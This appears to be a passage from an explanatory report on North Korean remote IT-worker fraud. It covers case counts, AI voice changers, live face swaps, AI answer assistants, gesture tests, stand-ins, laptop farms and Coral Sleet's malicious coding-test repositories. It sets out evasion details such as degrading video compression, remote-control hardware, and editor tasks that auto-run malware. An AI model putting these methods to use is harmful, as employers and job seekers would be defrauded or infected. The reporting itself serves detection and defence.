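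Many of the 76 offers probably never turned into lasting work. A company can withdraw an offer after a background check, and a new employee can lose the job within weeks. Nisos saw salaries from about $55,000 to $230,000. If all the offers had become year-long jobs at the lowest of those salaries, they would have paid $4.2 million, or $190,000 for each operative. MSMT's average of $10,000 a month comes to only $120,000 a year. The gap could also mean that this cell did unusually well or that MSMT's average is too low.

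### CrowdStrike's case counts

The number of workers found inside companies is a closer measure of how many jobs the groups hold. CrowdStrike publishes the best-known figures, from investigations for its customers, but it has measured something different in almost every report.

| Period | What CrowdStrike measured | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | All Famous Chollima incidents it responded to | 304, nearly 40% of them involving insiders |
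| July 2024 to June 2025 | Incidents in which operatives had obtained jobs | More than 320 |
| 2025 | All Famous Chollima activity | Twice the 2024 level |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | Famous Chollima's share of all intrusions on technology companies | 44% |

According to CrowdStrike's *2025 Global Threat Report* (2025), 40 per cent of the group's 304 incidents in 2024, or about 120, were insider cases. Most of its incidents that year therefore did not involve a fake employee.

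The next report's "over 320" cases in the year to June 2025 would then imply a very sudden rise. The second half of 2024 falls in both periods and can account for at most 120 of those cases, the total for all of 2024, so at least 200 would have to come from the first half of 2025. The scheme may have grown that fast, but CrowdStrike may also have counted differently, since one figure covers incidents it "responded to" and the other covers incidents its threat-hunting team investigated.

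CrowdStrike's wording also varies within the 2025 Threat Hunting Report. The introduction states that Famous Chollima infiltrated more than 320 companies, a 220 per cent increase on the previous year. The main text refers instead to more than 320 incidents, and one company can have several. According to CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike investigated 320 North Korean IT worker cases in the past year*, Adam Meyers, a senior CrowdStrike executive, described the 220 per cent to journalists as growth in Famous Chollima's activity, which could include the group's malware attacks on job seekers. If the percentage applies to fake employees, CrowdStrike found about 100 cases in the year to June 2024.

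CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) gives a growth rate for the whole group for calendar year 2025. Doubling 304 incidents would produce about 600, including malware attacks.

The 2026 figures are even harder to compare because they are shares of other totals. In June, CrowdStrike's *2026 Technology Threat Landscape Report* (2026) put Famous Chollima at 47 per cent of state-sponsored interactive intrusions on technology companies. In an interactive intrusion, a person operates inside the victim's systems. Financially motivated criminals were behind 65 per cent of all interactive activity against these companies. If state-backed groups made up the rest, Famous Chollima's share of the total was about 16 per cent. The same announcement attributes more than 58 per cent of state-sponsored "targeted" intrusions to groups linked to China. That share and Famous Chollima's 47 per cent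 add up to more than 100 per cent, so they must refer to different totals. Collins (2026) reported the 47 per cent figure for the news site TechRadar under the headline *North Korea accounts for almost half of all attacks against tech industry*, which omits that the figure covers only state-sponsored interactive intrusions.

Two months later, CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) attributed 44 per cent of all intrusions on technology companies to the group. The rise from 16 per cent can hardly represent two months of growth, because for the August report CrowdStrike had started to count automated attacks alongside interactive ones, and Famous Chollima carries out both. Early in 2026, for example, it planted malicious code in software projects to infect developers at cryptocurrency companies. The report connects the 44 per cent with "extensive IT worker infiltration operations",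 but does not give separate figures for the workers and the malware. THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026) concluded that the wider scope makes a simple multi-year chart of intrusion growth inappropriate.

Even a count with a fixed definition would measure what investigators found. A worker hired in 2022 whom CrowdStrike discovered in 2025 adds to the 2025 total. As companies read about prosecutions and learn the warning signs, more of them check their own staff and call for help, and investigators recognise cases sooner as they gain experience. CrowdStrike can also gain customers. All of these would raise the count even if the number of workers stayed the same. The figures could equally be too low, because they leave out every worker whom nobody has caught and every case that went to another firm.

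CrowdStrike and Nisos both sell protection against the problem they are measuring. This can affect how they present cases, though it is no reason to think they invented any. In its press release for the 2025 report, CrowdStrike said that North Korean groups "infiltrate 320+ companies using GenAI accelerated attacks", which implies that AI played a part in every case. The report itself describes evidence of AI use in some investigations and relies on outside sources for other parts of its account. Nisos tells readers that any company hiring remote technology staff is a target, then directs them to its own hiring-security product.

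CrowdStrike also reported that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries", including Famous Chollima, rose by 89 per cent in 2025, but this figure does not show how much of the rise was due to AI. CrowdStrike puts a group in that category after finding that it uses AI, and a busier group leaves more evidence to find. Without the growth rate for similar groups that do not use AI, it is unclear whether AI made groups more active, active groups were quicker to adopt AI, or both. In the same report, CrowdStrike makes the more modest assessment that, for now, AI mainly improves methods that attackers already had.

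## Getting through interviews

In a video interview, the employer sees and hears the applicant for the first time. The person on the call has to look like the persona, sound plausible and answer questions about the work. Voice-changing software can alter how a worker sounds, a live face swap can put another face on the video, and a language model can suggest answers while the interviewer waits. These AI tools have to produce results in seconds or fractions of a second, which causes many of their flaws.

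### Changing the voice

Voice-changing software alters the sound from the worker's microphone before it reaches the call. Simple programs only shift the pitch. More advanced ones use a model trained on recorded speech, which keeps the words but replaces the qualities that make a voice recognisable. The software needs a short stretch of sound before it can convert it, so the new voice comes out slightly late and may lag behind the worker's lips. Background noise can garble the new voice. The software doesn't change the worker's vocabulary, grammar or hesitations, so it is little help to someone who can't hold a conversation in English.

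In June 2025, Microsoft reported that North Korean IT workers were experimenting with voice-changing software. In March 2026, it reported that it had seen the North Korean group Jasper Sleet use such software in interviews to hide accents and pass as Western candidates. Neither report gives the number of these interviews or how many led to a job.

### Replacing the face

Face-swapping software works on one frame of video at a time. It finds the face, marks points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and generates another person's face with the same position and expression. It then places this face over the original and blends the edges. A program called a virtual camera sends the result to the video-call software as if it came from an ordinary webcam.

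A worker using a stolen identity can make the face on the identity document match the face on the call by altering either one. Microsoft found workers putting their own faces into the documents. The security firm ESET found workers swapping the impersonated person's face into live video, according to the trade publication Biometric Update.

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, points out two further advantages for the workers. One operator can interview for the same job several times as different people, and the operator's real face is less likely to appear on a wanted poster.

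In 2025, Unit 42 tested how hard it is to make a live face swap. A researcher with no experience of image manipulation made a passable one in 70 minutes, using free software, pictures of people who don't exist, and a computer with a graphics card bought in late 2020. The slowest step was setting up the virtual camera. A more powerful graphics card produced a sharper picture. The researcher did not try to fool an interviewer with the video.

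The FBI said in January 2025 that North Korean workers had used face swapping in video interviews. Hackread's *North Korean Hackers Caught on Video Using AI Filters* describes members of Famous Chollima who took the identities and CVs of real engineers, then used live face filters to interview with cryptocurrency companies. CrowdStrike told Fortune (2025) that its investigators had seen workers search for face-swapping apps and pay for premium deepfake subscriptions during operations.

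The evidence of North Korean involvement is less direct in a case at a Polish AI company, documented by the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer. The company interviewed two candidates with artificial faces and suspected they were the same person, partly because the second seemed much more confident in a technical interview the first had already taken. Unit 42 linked the case to North Korea because the technical details matched the known habits of North Korean IT workers.

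These reports leave little doubt that some workers have used live face swaps, but none of them shows how common the practice is. As of June 2025, however, Microsoft had not itself seen anyone combine AI voice and video. In March 2026 it listed live video overlays among the methods used by "threat actors" in general, but attributed only voice changing to Jasper Sleet specifically. Disguising face and voice together is therefore technically possible, but Microsoft has not described a North Korean worker doing it.

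### Suggesting the answers

An AI answer assistant turns the interviewer's speech into text, sends the text to a language model and displays the reply for the candidate to read aloud. Each step takes time, so the candidate may pause, repeat the question or talk vaguely until the answer appears. If the software mishears a technical term, the candidate may fluently answer the wrong question. Questions about the persona's past are also difficult, because the model will have to invent answers unless the worker has supplied the details.

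The clearest example of AI use during interviews is the cell that Nisos studied, whose members displayed ChatGPT's answers over the video call. The Wall Street Journal followed another small team, led by someone codenamed "Eagle Vision", for more than a year and obtained recordings of its interviews. According to Asia Business Daily's *Using AI to Answer Interview Questions and Alter Faces*, one recording shows a worker asking ChatGPT for answers to software engineering questions just before an interview. The team applied to more than 1,000 companies in just over three months and received at least nine offers, but it is unclear from these totals how much AI contributed.

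Okta, which sells software for managing staff logins, found in *How AI services power the DPRK’s IT contracting scams* (2025) that a few facilitators were scheduling interviews for many personas. They used services that put all the personas' phone, email and chat accounts on one screen. Some tools in these services could transcribe and summarise conversations or translate speech as people talked. Okta also found, according to Cyber Daily, that workers used AI mock interviews to check whether their face overlays were believable. The mock interview services also claimed to give advice on lighting, video filters and conversation.

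Interviewers can easily misread the signs that a candidate is using an AI answer assistant. A Nisos investigator who interviewed a suspected North Korean worker said his replies were choppy, as if he was putting them together as he spoke, and his English was much weaker than his CV suggested. He may have been reading from a screen or translating in his head, though someone reading a complete answer from ChatGPT would probably have sounded more fluent. Honest candidates also pause and look at notes, and some use the same assistants.

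### Movements that break a face swap

A live face swap looks best when the candidate faces the camera and sits fairly still in steady light. If the head turns quickly, the software can lose track of the points it uses to position the new face, which may then slip or flicker. A sideways view is difficult because the software may have few pictures of that person from the side. When a hand passes in front of the face, the software has to separate the two and may distort both. A sudden change of light can leave the new face lit differently from the neck and hair. The extra processing can also delay the picture enough for the lips to fall out of sync with the voice.

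Employers can use tests meant to produce these faults. Unit 42 suggests asking candidates to turn to the side, tilt an ear to the shoulder, look at the ceiling or floor, and pass a hand over the face. In 2025 it considered the hand test the most effective. The FBI also recommended the hand test in July of that year, along with checks that don't involve the face. Employers can ask for an unobscured background, or have candidates point the camera out of the window and answer questions about where they claim to be.

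Some companies ask candidates to criticise Kim Jong Un, North Korea's leader, because they expect a North Korean to be afraid to do it. This tests loyalty or fear but doesn't check whether the video is real, and anyone from another country can pass.

Video calls can also hide the faults in a face swap. *Discussion Paper* (Frankovits and Mirsky, 2023) explains that calls compress the picture heavily, which removes some of the fine detail that detection software looks for. A fraudster can make the compression worse on purpose, and the other person will probably blame the connection. If the employer checks for a fake only at the start of a call, the fraudster can switch the face swap on afterwards. For these reasons, Frankovits and Mirsky recommend active challenges and checks on information outside the video, such as where the call comes from.

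### How reliable the tests are

*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026), a study from Brno University of Technology, tested the gestures against live deepfakes. Six volunteers recorded 108 sessions, 36 as themselves and 72 with their faces swapped for those of 24 other people. The swaps used either DeepFaceLive, which needs a model trained for a particular face, or FaceFusion, which works from a few photographs. Each volunteer sat still for two seconds, then made five to nine gestures in random order. Detection software not trained on either program's output scored how fake each stretch of video looked.

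The researchers mainly measured how likely the software was to score a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine recording. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect detector would give 1. The software reached 0.878 when the volunteers sat still and 0.988 when the researchers averaged its scores across all the gestures. Some of that improvement may come from having more video to judge. The results for each type of gesture were as follows.

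| What the volunteer did | DeepFaceLive | FaceFusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sat still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changed expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turned or leaned the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covered part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Combined two actions | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Six people are too few to rank the gestures with confidence. Covering the face made FaceFusion's fakes harder to detect, and this was the only difference from sitting still whose 95 per cent interval excluded zero. The researchers had turned on an optional FaceFusion setting that keeps hands and other objects visible in front of the new face. They consider this a plausible explanation but never ran the same test with the setting off. An interviewer might notice distortions that the detector missed, but a candidate who passes a hand in front of their face without any visible fault has not proved that the face is real.

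Volunteers also typically took about a second longer to complete a gesture with a swapped face than without one, and the difference was clearest when they covered their faces. Software can measure this delay, but an interviewer would struggle to interpret it, because a slow connection or a candidate who needs a moment to understand the instruction could also cause it.

The complete system, which combined the detector with a check that people had made the right gestures, accepted two of the 72 fakes and rejected four of the 36 genuine recordings. At that rate, an employer would wrongly suspect one honest candidate in nine. The researchers left out sessions in which someone ran out of time, so the system's error rates across all attempts could be different.

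There is less evidence on how well people detect live fakes. Unit 42 cites work by Govind Mittal's team at New York University as evidence that fast head movements, exaggerated expressions and sudden changes of light help people spot fakes with high accuracy. But the team's test, called GOTCHA, used recordings of 47 people and face-swapping systems from around 2022. Firc and colleagues found that changing expression did not clearly help against the newer programs, although they measured software rather than human judgement.

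Other detection methods also have problems. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) describes software that detects deepfakes by tracking where people look during a two-person video call. It was right 82.5 per cent of the time on the researchers' own recordings. The researchers warned that it could mistake real people for deepfakes if they have a squint or their gaze differs for social reasons.

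General-purpose AI models have been unreliable at detecting deepfakes in testing. In *LLMs Are Not Yet Ready for Deepfake Image Detection*, Tariq, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed four models 30 still frames containing swapped or re-animated faces. GPT-4o detected 77 per cent of them and Grok 3 detected none. The test did not include live video, and newer models may do much better.

Even a perfect deepfake detector might not stop a fraudulent hire. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, argue that researchers should measure whether a defence prevents the harm, because a warning may come too late or the recipient may ignore it. In one of their examples, a suspected deepfake applicant in Japan withdrew when the employer required them to attend in person. Later checks linked the identity to a real executive. In another case, someone impersonated a Ferrari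 executive, and the recipient stopped the attempt by asking about something only the real executive would know. An employer usually can't test an applicant this way, because the two have never met.

### People hired to attend

Gesture tests do not work against a stand-in, because the face on the screen is real. Some cells have their own callers, such as the recruit in McKenzie's investigation, and others pay outsiders. On 13 October 2026, the FBI reported that North Korean workers were relying more on facilitators and paying them for a wider range of services, including appearing on camera and taking part in interviews. The workers advertise some of this work on job boards as simple freelance tasks. To explain why they need help, they may claim to be East Asians who need a temporary presence in the United States, or Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine. They also hire freelancers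 in South Asia and West Africa to take interviews.

*Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which eleven governments issued in July, warns that stand-ins increasingly attend interviews and even meet employers in person. Some keep standing in after the worker is hired. A man in Ohio told the Wall Street Journal that he had attended company meetings and shared a $75,000 job with someone else.

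The most detailed evidence comes from internal documents that Flare published in April 2026, including weekly reports in which North Korean operators recorded their applications, interviews and recruitment. One operator, codenamed Sea, controlled the LinkedIn profile of an invented American programmer called Jack Long. After recruiting a developer in Iran named Hasan, Sea rewrote Long's CV to match Hasan's real skills and began applying for more than 100 jobs a day. When a company replied, Hasan took the interview as Jack Long. If a stand-in failed an interview, some operators reviewed the recording and gave feedback.

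Flare identified at least 14 named Iranian recruits and found that at least two Iranians had received formal offer letters from American employers. The 14 were at different stages, so some may never have attended an interview. At least four North Korean cells were recruiting Iranians. One operator reported in a single entry that he or she had contacted more than 50 Iranian developers, though most of these contacts may have led to nothing.

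Flare also found the recruiters' side of the correspondence on a computer it linked to a North Korean internal network. An operator using the name Michael told candidates that their country was under sanctions and asked if they were comfortable working under another person's identity. So at least some recruits knew they would be deceiving employers, though Michael lied to them about himself, claiming he had moved to the United States in 2016. One offer letter, with a start date in August 2024, set pay at $500 a month for a part-time "Interview Associate", rising to $2,700 once the recruit had a placement. Another pitch offered $5,000 or more for American jobs. People who couldn't do the technical work could earn $1,500 a month just for attending company meetings.

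NBC News reported these findings on 11 September 2026. Hong Ji-hee's summary for the South Korean news site iNews24, *北, 서방 IT기업 위장취업 위해 외국인 대리면접까지* (2026), repeats Flare's figures of 14 recruits and two offers, so it is not a separate count. Flare names Saudi Arabia as one of the other countries involved, while Hong names South Africa, probably because an operator's note mentioned new recruits in "Iran, Syria and SA".

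### Whether better detection caused the change

Hong attributes the use of stand-ins to stricter identity checks. North Koreans used AI filters to get through video interviews, Hong says, until some companies began asking candidates to make various movements. The Wall Street Journal's findings suggest a similar shift at an earlier stage, when the Eagle Vision team turned to face-altering tools as hiring managers got better at spotting fraud. The FBI also lists improved detection among the reasons for hiring facilitators, along with pressure from law enforcement and the wish to hold more jobs at once.

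The dates only partly fit this explanation. In May 2024, the FBI listed attending virtual interviews among facilitators' services, and an operator was looking up Iranian, Syrian and Lebanese developers by name. Eight months later, the FBI warned that North Korean workers were using face swaps in interviews. It recommended the hand test more than a year after May 2024, so the 2025 advice can't have started the recruitment of stand-ins. An older warning could have played a part. Frankovits and Mirsky note that in June 2022 the FBI warned of criminals using live deepfakes in interviews for remote jobs. Some employers may have begun checking for fakes then.

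The operators also wanted good English and programming skills, which a face swap can't provide. One searched online for whether Iranians or Lebanese speak better English, and several rejected candidates whose English was too weak. Sea needed someone who could solve programming problems in an interview. A team sending 100 applications a day for one persona also needs people to answer the calls, whether or not employers look for deepfakes. Hong says a labour shortage is probably why North Korean teams now also pay foreigners to do the actual work.

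"Detection" can also involve more than spotting a false face. One of the weekly reports that Flare found predicted that a job at a large American telecommunications company would end because of a fingerprint test. Neither video software nor a stand-in in Tehran can help with such a test, but a facilitator in the United States can give fingerprints or take a drug test. Checks like these could therefore explain the demand for Americans better than the demand for Iranians.

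Better detection has probably encouraged the use of stand-ins, but it was not the only cause of the increase, and its share is unknown. Neither the FBI nor Flare has published the proportion of interviews that stand-ins attended before and after employers tightened their checks. Investigators may also be finding more stand-ins because they now look for them. A more convincing test would compare how often stand-ins appear at employers that use gesture checks and at similar employers that do not.

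In June 2025, Microsoft said that combined AI voice and video might let workers attend interviews themselves instead of relying on stand-ins. Sixteen months later, the FBI reported wider use of facilitators. The software may still improve enough to replace facilitators, but so far workers have had good reasons to pay real people.

An employer can still catch a stand-in by keeping pictures from the interview and comparing them with the person who later appears at work, as the FBI recommended in July 2025. This check fails if the stand-in is also paid to attend work meetings.

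## Doing the job after being hired

An interview lasts about an hour, but keeping the job often means months of replying to colleagues in the right tone, joining meetings and handing in code that other programmers will read. The worker may be doing all of this for more than one employer.

### AI in the working day

According to Microsoft, Jasper Sleet's workers use AI to overcome the language barrier, answer colleagues quickly and do enough work to satisfy the employer. A worker can paste in a message, ask what it means and then ask for a reply. Microsoft gives the example "help me respond to this email". Many ordinary employees use AI in the same way, as Microsoft's researchers pointed out, so an employer that found this request in its records would learn almost nothing from it.

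Microsoft also described people using AI to answer technical questions, write short pieces of code and keep the same tone across emails, chat and documents, although it attributed these uses to "threat actors" in general. A consistent tone is particularly useful to North Korean teams because several people may write as one persona. Eleven governments warned in a July 2026 alert, published on the FBI's website, that the person behind an account may change with the time of day. The Beijing cell that GitLab investigated kept samples of writing for such handovers. A language model could do the same job faster by rewriting everyone's drafts in one style.

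Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) contains the most detailed breakdown of this work. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had banned a "large number" of accounts that it linked to North Korean IT workers using public reporting and information from other organisations. It sorted their activity into four groups.

| What the accounts used Claude for | Share of activity |
| --- | --- |
| Frontend development (the parts of a website or app that users see) | 61% |
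| General programming and scripts | 26% |
| Interview preparation | 10% |
| Backend development (the parts that run on a server) | 3% |

Anthropic also estimated that about 80 per cent of the use was consistent with doing a current job. Programming of all kinds comes to 90 per cent, so if both figures measure the same activity, some of the programming was for other purposes, perhaps coding tests or portfolios. Anthropic did not define "activity" or give the number of accounts, which makes it hard to conclude more. The table also has no row for emails or translation, though Anthropic wrote that the workers depended on Claude for both.

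Anthropic wrote simulated requests to show what the workers asked. In one, the user asks how to check whether the programming language Go is installed. In others, users ask how to use Outlook, what a line containing a database address means, and how to set up two widely used server tools together. Some requests have nothing to do with programming. One user asks about the symbol "^_^", and another needs help with a colleague's cheerful message about the first picnic of the season. A worker who claims to have grown up in Florida can't ask the colleague to explain such a message without raising suspicion.

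### Jo and the closet in Florida

AI companies see the requests these workers send to their models but little of the rest of the job. Nisos saw the employer's side by knowingly hiring one of them. The worker, "Jo", was the supposed AI architect who had applied in June 2025 with a CV copied from the company's own job advert. He called himself Joseph and looked like a teenager, according to *The Cell* (2026), the security company Rubrik's summary of a podcast episode it co-produced.

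Nisos' *Exposing a Fraudulent DPRK Candidate* (2026) describes Jo's video interview on 24 June, during which he kept looking away from the camera. An interviewer asked how Hurricane George, which had supposedly hit Florida within the past week, had affected him. There had been no such storm that week. Jo looked at another screen, said "How can I say?" and then answered. He had used the same phrase before other answers he couldn't have scripted, which suggested to Nisos that he was waiting for a chatbot. In Nisos' *From Red Flags to Laptop Farms*, he reports only "minor rain and wind" at his home.

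The interviewers also asked him to demonstrate some of his earlier work live. He said he had connection problems and ended the call, according to Nisos' *Hiring an Insider Threat…On Purpose*. He may not have been able to explain the work, or it may have been someone else's.

Nisos gave him a fake contract and sent a laptop fitted with monitoring software. The delivery address differed from the one on his CV and had no connection to the Florida resident whose identity he was using. When the investigators turned on the laptop's camera, they saw a walk-in closet with wire shelves and a row of open laptops. Rubrik reports that the logos on the other screens belonged to a healthcare company, an insurance brokerage and a mortgage company. Nisos counted about 40 devices on the network, 20 of them in active use as part of the laptop farm.

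The operators controlled the laptops with PiKVMs, KVM-over-IP devices that work even before a laptop's operating system starts and that company security software has trouble detecting. They also used Tailscale, a service that joins devices in different places into one private, encrypted network. This let them reach machines in several American homes as if they were all in the same building.

Jo's own location is less certain. According to Rubrik, a tracking link that Nisos had hidden in a document for new employees was triggered from China. Nisos traced his internet addresses to the VPN service Astrill, which could have hidden his real location.

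He then signed in to his personal Google account on the monitored laptop, which exposed his saved passwords. The one for Discord led Nisos to the records of his 22-person cell. Members used the Discord server to announce new jobs and, sometimes only days later, that the same person had lost one. They collected failures in a channel called "horror" so that others could learn from them. They also exchanged advice on questions that might catch out a foreigner, such as what a university's mascot is.

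The laptops in the closet belonged to many employers, but the farm also served other workers, so the laptops don't show how many jobs Jo had. Where Nisos could identify the other companies, it told them they had hired fraudulent workers. When Nisos cancelled Jo's job and asked for the laptop back, the parcel had a new return address, so Nisos concluded that the farm was moving.

### Three developers at work

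Nisos learned a lot about Jo's cell but has published less about the quality of his programming. Eldritch and García could watch the work itself. The three people they hired for their fake cryptocurrency start-up, who went by Angelo, Jack and Lucas, worked on virtual desktops (computers that run on a remote server). The malware-analysis company ANY.RUN supplied these desktops and recorded the files, network connections and almost every click. In an earlier investigation, *Smile, You're on Camera*, Eldritch and García had posed as facilitators and lent workers "laptops" that were really the same kind of recorded system.

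Angelo was to write the start-up's smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Jack was responsible for the website and Lucas for the backend. They first checked the machines' hardware and which country the machines appeared to be in. Angelo then made much the same mistake as Jo by signing in to his Google account with synchronisation on, which copied his browsing history, saved passwords and browser extensions to a machine the researchers controlled.

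All three used ChatGPT heavily for writing and programming. They asked it about things they didn't understand and had it complete assignments instead of asking their employer what was wanted. They also had Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and extensions for storing prompts and for help with job applications and interviews.

The results were poor. Jack's website looked to the researchers like generic AI output. Angelo and Lucas had to look up the basics of smart contracts that can be updated later. While trying to get free test currency to try out their program, they pasted a web address into the box meant for a wallet address. After failing to get any, they complained to ChatGPT that "all of them require real money now" and carried on without it.

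Jack also struggled with English and seemed to read from a live translation tool during meetings. At one daily meeting, the tool apparently failed shortly before his turn to speak. The researchers saw him panic and feign illness, and they excused him. Such a failure is easier to hide in email, where a worker can take several minutes to translate a message.

Three workers are too few to represent thousands, and the researchers deliberately made the workers' tasks harder. They cut network connections, made the mouse pointer disappear and trapped Angelo in an endless series of CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to block bots) before wiping his unsaved work. They also wanted to hire suspected North Koreans, so they had no reason to reject weak programmers. A genuine employer might have turned all three away. Still, the recordings show skilled-sounding applicants getting stuck on simple steps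 with ChatGPT open in front of them. They could get code from ChatGPT, but they still had to recognise what had gone wrong.

### Several employers, one persona

AI can shorten the work for each employer, but two meetings can still take place at the same time. Members of Jo's cell agreed on who would attend which meeting, according to Rubrik. The people at the fake start-up used a website to share two-factor codes, the temporary numbers that protect a login. Sharing them lets one person sign in to an account that another normally uses.

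The top performer on the cell's leaderboard had 26,688 applications and 5,781 interviews. If those totals cover the same nine months as the cell's other figures, they come to about 30 interviews every working day. Nobody could attend that many and also do a programming job, so other people must have taken many of the interviews, unless the numbers are wrong.

Outsiders also do some of the programming. In October 2026 the FBI reported that workers increasingly pay freelancers a fraction of the salary to do the assignments, and that freelancers sometimes take over an entire job. Jo's cell found its "bidders" in India, the Philippines and Nigeria.

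These arrangements can also fail for ordinary reasons, such as a dispute over pay. When Nisos told one chief executive that an employee was a North Korean operative, the executive had already realised that something was odd. The employee had vanished, and in his place a developer in India was demanding $10,000 in back pay for building a whole app. The developer, whom the company had never interviewed, had apparently been doing the work it was paying for.

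Anthropic predicted in August 2025 that AI would probably let each worker hold several jobs that they could not otherwise combine. In a similar claim that month, CrowdStrike attributed most of the workers' success to automating and streamlining the process of getting and keeping jobs, Fortune reported. Neither company compared how many jobs workers could hold with and without AI.

The growth in subcontracting suggests that the claim has limits. More than a year after Anthropic's prediction, the workers were still paying people to do programming that AI was supposed to make easy. If AI could handle a second job almost by itself, a worker would have less reason to share the salary. But workers also use paid helpers to avoid detection and to hold more jobs, so someone who can manage three jobs with AI instead of one might still hire a helper for a fourth.

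### Whether the workers can program

Anthropic concluded from its accounts that the operators "do not appear to be able to write code", fix problems or even communicate professionally without Claude. North Korea had trained its IT workers for years at institutions such as Kim Il Sung University and Kim Chaek University of Technology, and could send out only as many as it had trained. Anthropic argued that AI removed this limit by letting people with little skill get and keep engineering jobs.

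Others describe a much more capable workforce. Microsoft called the workers highly skilled in June 2025 and reported that some victims had considered them among their most talented employees. The eleven governments wrote in July 2026 that the workers "often possess high-level skills" in IT. Flare's *North Korean IT Worker Employment Fraud* (2026), based on research with IBM's security team X-Force, describes them as skilled professionals.

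The two descriptions may be of different people on the same team, such as the callers and developers in McKenzie's investigation. If a caller like Jasmine, who had no technical skills, asked Claude to explain some code before a meeting, Anthropic would see a user who couldn't program, even though the client was receiving finished work from a competent developer.

Subcontracting makes employers' praise harder to interpret, because the code a manager admires may have been written by a freelancer in Pakistan or by Claude. Microsoft reported what some employers had said about results and did not describe a test of who produced them. Companies are also more likely to remember their most talented employees. A worker who lost a "dream job" within days would be much less likely to be recorded as a success or an especially good colleague.

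Anthropic's evidence has a different weakness, because the company could see that people asked for help but not what they could do without it. Experienced programmers ask basic questions when they use an unfamiliar tool, and a website specialist might well need instructions for a server. It is harder to explain why a supposed senior developer wouldn't recognise a database address. Even so, a worker who gives Claude every routine task because it is quicker would look much like one who can't do the tasks.

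Anthropic also relied on "public reporting" for its statement that these operators were working at Fortune 500 companies. Some of its account holders seemed weak at programming, and others had reported that North Koreans had kept jobs at large companies, but Anthropic did not show that these were the same people. This is the biggest gap in its argument, because some of the weakest users may have been trainees, callers, or people who soon lost their jobs.

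Timing could also explain part of the disagreement. Microsoft had followed the scheme since 2020, when workers had to write code without today's models, while Anthropic studied people who used Claude. North Korea could have a core of well-trained programmers from the earlier period and a growing number of less capable recruits who rely on AI. Anthropic's accounts and the three developers at the fake start-up would fit the second group.

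Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) makes a similar claim about hackers. It describes individuals attacking many victims in campaigns that would until recently have needed several skilled operators. This makes it more plausible that AI can replace some training, especially as models improve. But colleagues expect an employee to explain work as well as deliver it. Jack could get code from ChatGPT but couldn't speak at a meeting when his translation tool failed.

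Both descriptions can therefore be true, and the best-supported explanation is the division of labour. The evidence does not show that untrained people now make up most of the workforce, or that many of them keep demanding jobs with only AI to help them. Investigators could learn more by giving the same workers similar tasks with and without a model, while making sure nobody else had access to their accounts.

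### What the employer loses

A company can lose data even when the worker does nothing except the job. The FBI found that most of the workers have to record their screens so that their daily activity can be tracked. The recordings may include source code, customer records and private messages. The worker records on a separate computer, which may be several connections away from the employer's laptop, so monitoring software on the laptop may not detect it. For this reason the FBI says that the workers "almost always" take data. That includes routine recordings, so it doesn't mean that almost all of them set out to steal secrets.

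Some workers deliberately copy company material. The *North Korea IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) from WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, describes workers copying company code repositories to their own profiles and personal cloud accounts. Programmers often need access to a repository, which holds a project's code and the history of its changes, so the first signs of copying can look like normal work. Workers may also try to collect passwords and session cookies, the small files that keep a browser signed in to a website.

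After the employer discovers the fraud, the worker can use the copies for extortion. WaterISAC cites a January 2025 FBI notice that workers had held stolen data and code hostage until companies met ransom demands, and that some had published a victim's code. In the podcast that Rubrik co-produced, Michael Barnhart of DTEX described one email that threatened to release source code, sell access to more capable attackers, and hold the company's intellectual property hostage. Extortion usually makes more sense after dismissal, since a worker who threatens an unsuspecting employer gives up a salary.

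*Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker Threat*, from CSIS, a research institute in Washington, adds that some groups install backdoors, which are hidden ways to return to a company's systems. It also cites cases in which workers became developers at cryptocurrency companies and stole hundreds of millions of dollars in assets. A single theft of that size could be worth more than a year's wages for the entire cell that Nisos studied.

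None of these accounts gives a rate for theft or extortion among hired workers. Microsoft (2026) says only that their access leads to data theft, extortion or further attacks "in some cases". Nisos found that Jo's cell focused on earning salaries rather than conventional cybercrime. Copying a repository or writing a threatening email doesn't require AI, so AI adds to these risks mainly by helping someone get hired and stay long enough to gain access. Subcontracting can also expose the same material to another unvetted person.

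Even a worker who only wants a salary can end up at a sensitive workplace. A placement firm told Nisos that it had placed one of the workers under investigation at an American nuclear utility. Screenshots from the cell's Discord server showed a training screen that looked like an industrial control panel but had no connection to live equipment. The utility had fired the worker before Nisos contacted it.

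## Coral Sleet's malware and infrastructure

Coral Sleet targets job seekers. Its operators pose as recruiters, or as a whole company, and offer a programmer an interview. Unlike a fake employee, who has to get hired and then keep the job, they only need the programmer to run their code once, because malware hidden in it gives them access to the computer.

### Fake recruiters and coding tests

The best-known campaign of this kind is Contagious Interview. Microsoft (2026) traced it to at least December 2022 and was still finding it at business software suppliers and at media and communications companies. The attackers usually pose as recruiters for cryptocurrency traders or firms that sell AI products. They discuss the candidate's technical experience and then set a coding exercise.

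Many software companies give job candidates coding exercises. The candidate downloads a project from GitHub or a similar site, fixes a fault or adds a feature, and sends it back. In this campaign, the project contains malicious code. Microsoft found one that looked like a blockchain game. Running the project starts the malware, and in newer versions just opening it can do so. Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, prompts the user to confirm whether they trust the project's author. If they do, the editor automatically runs tasks listed in the project, one of which downloads the malware.

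In *Inside Lazarus*, a study for the security company Expel, Hutchins (2026) found that some attackers also put malicious code in the project itself, in case the candidate uses a different editor or has switched off the automatic tasks. Other versions of the scam need no coding test. In these, according to Microsoft, the candidate visits a fake interview website, sees an invented technical error and pastes in a command that supposedly fixes it.

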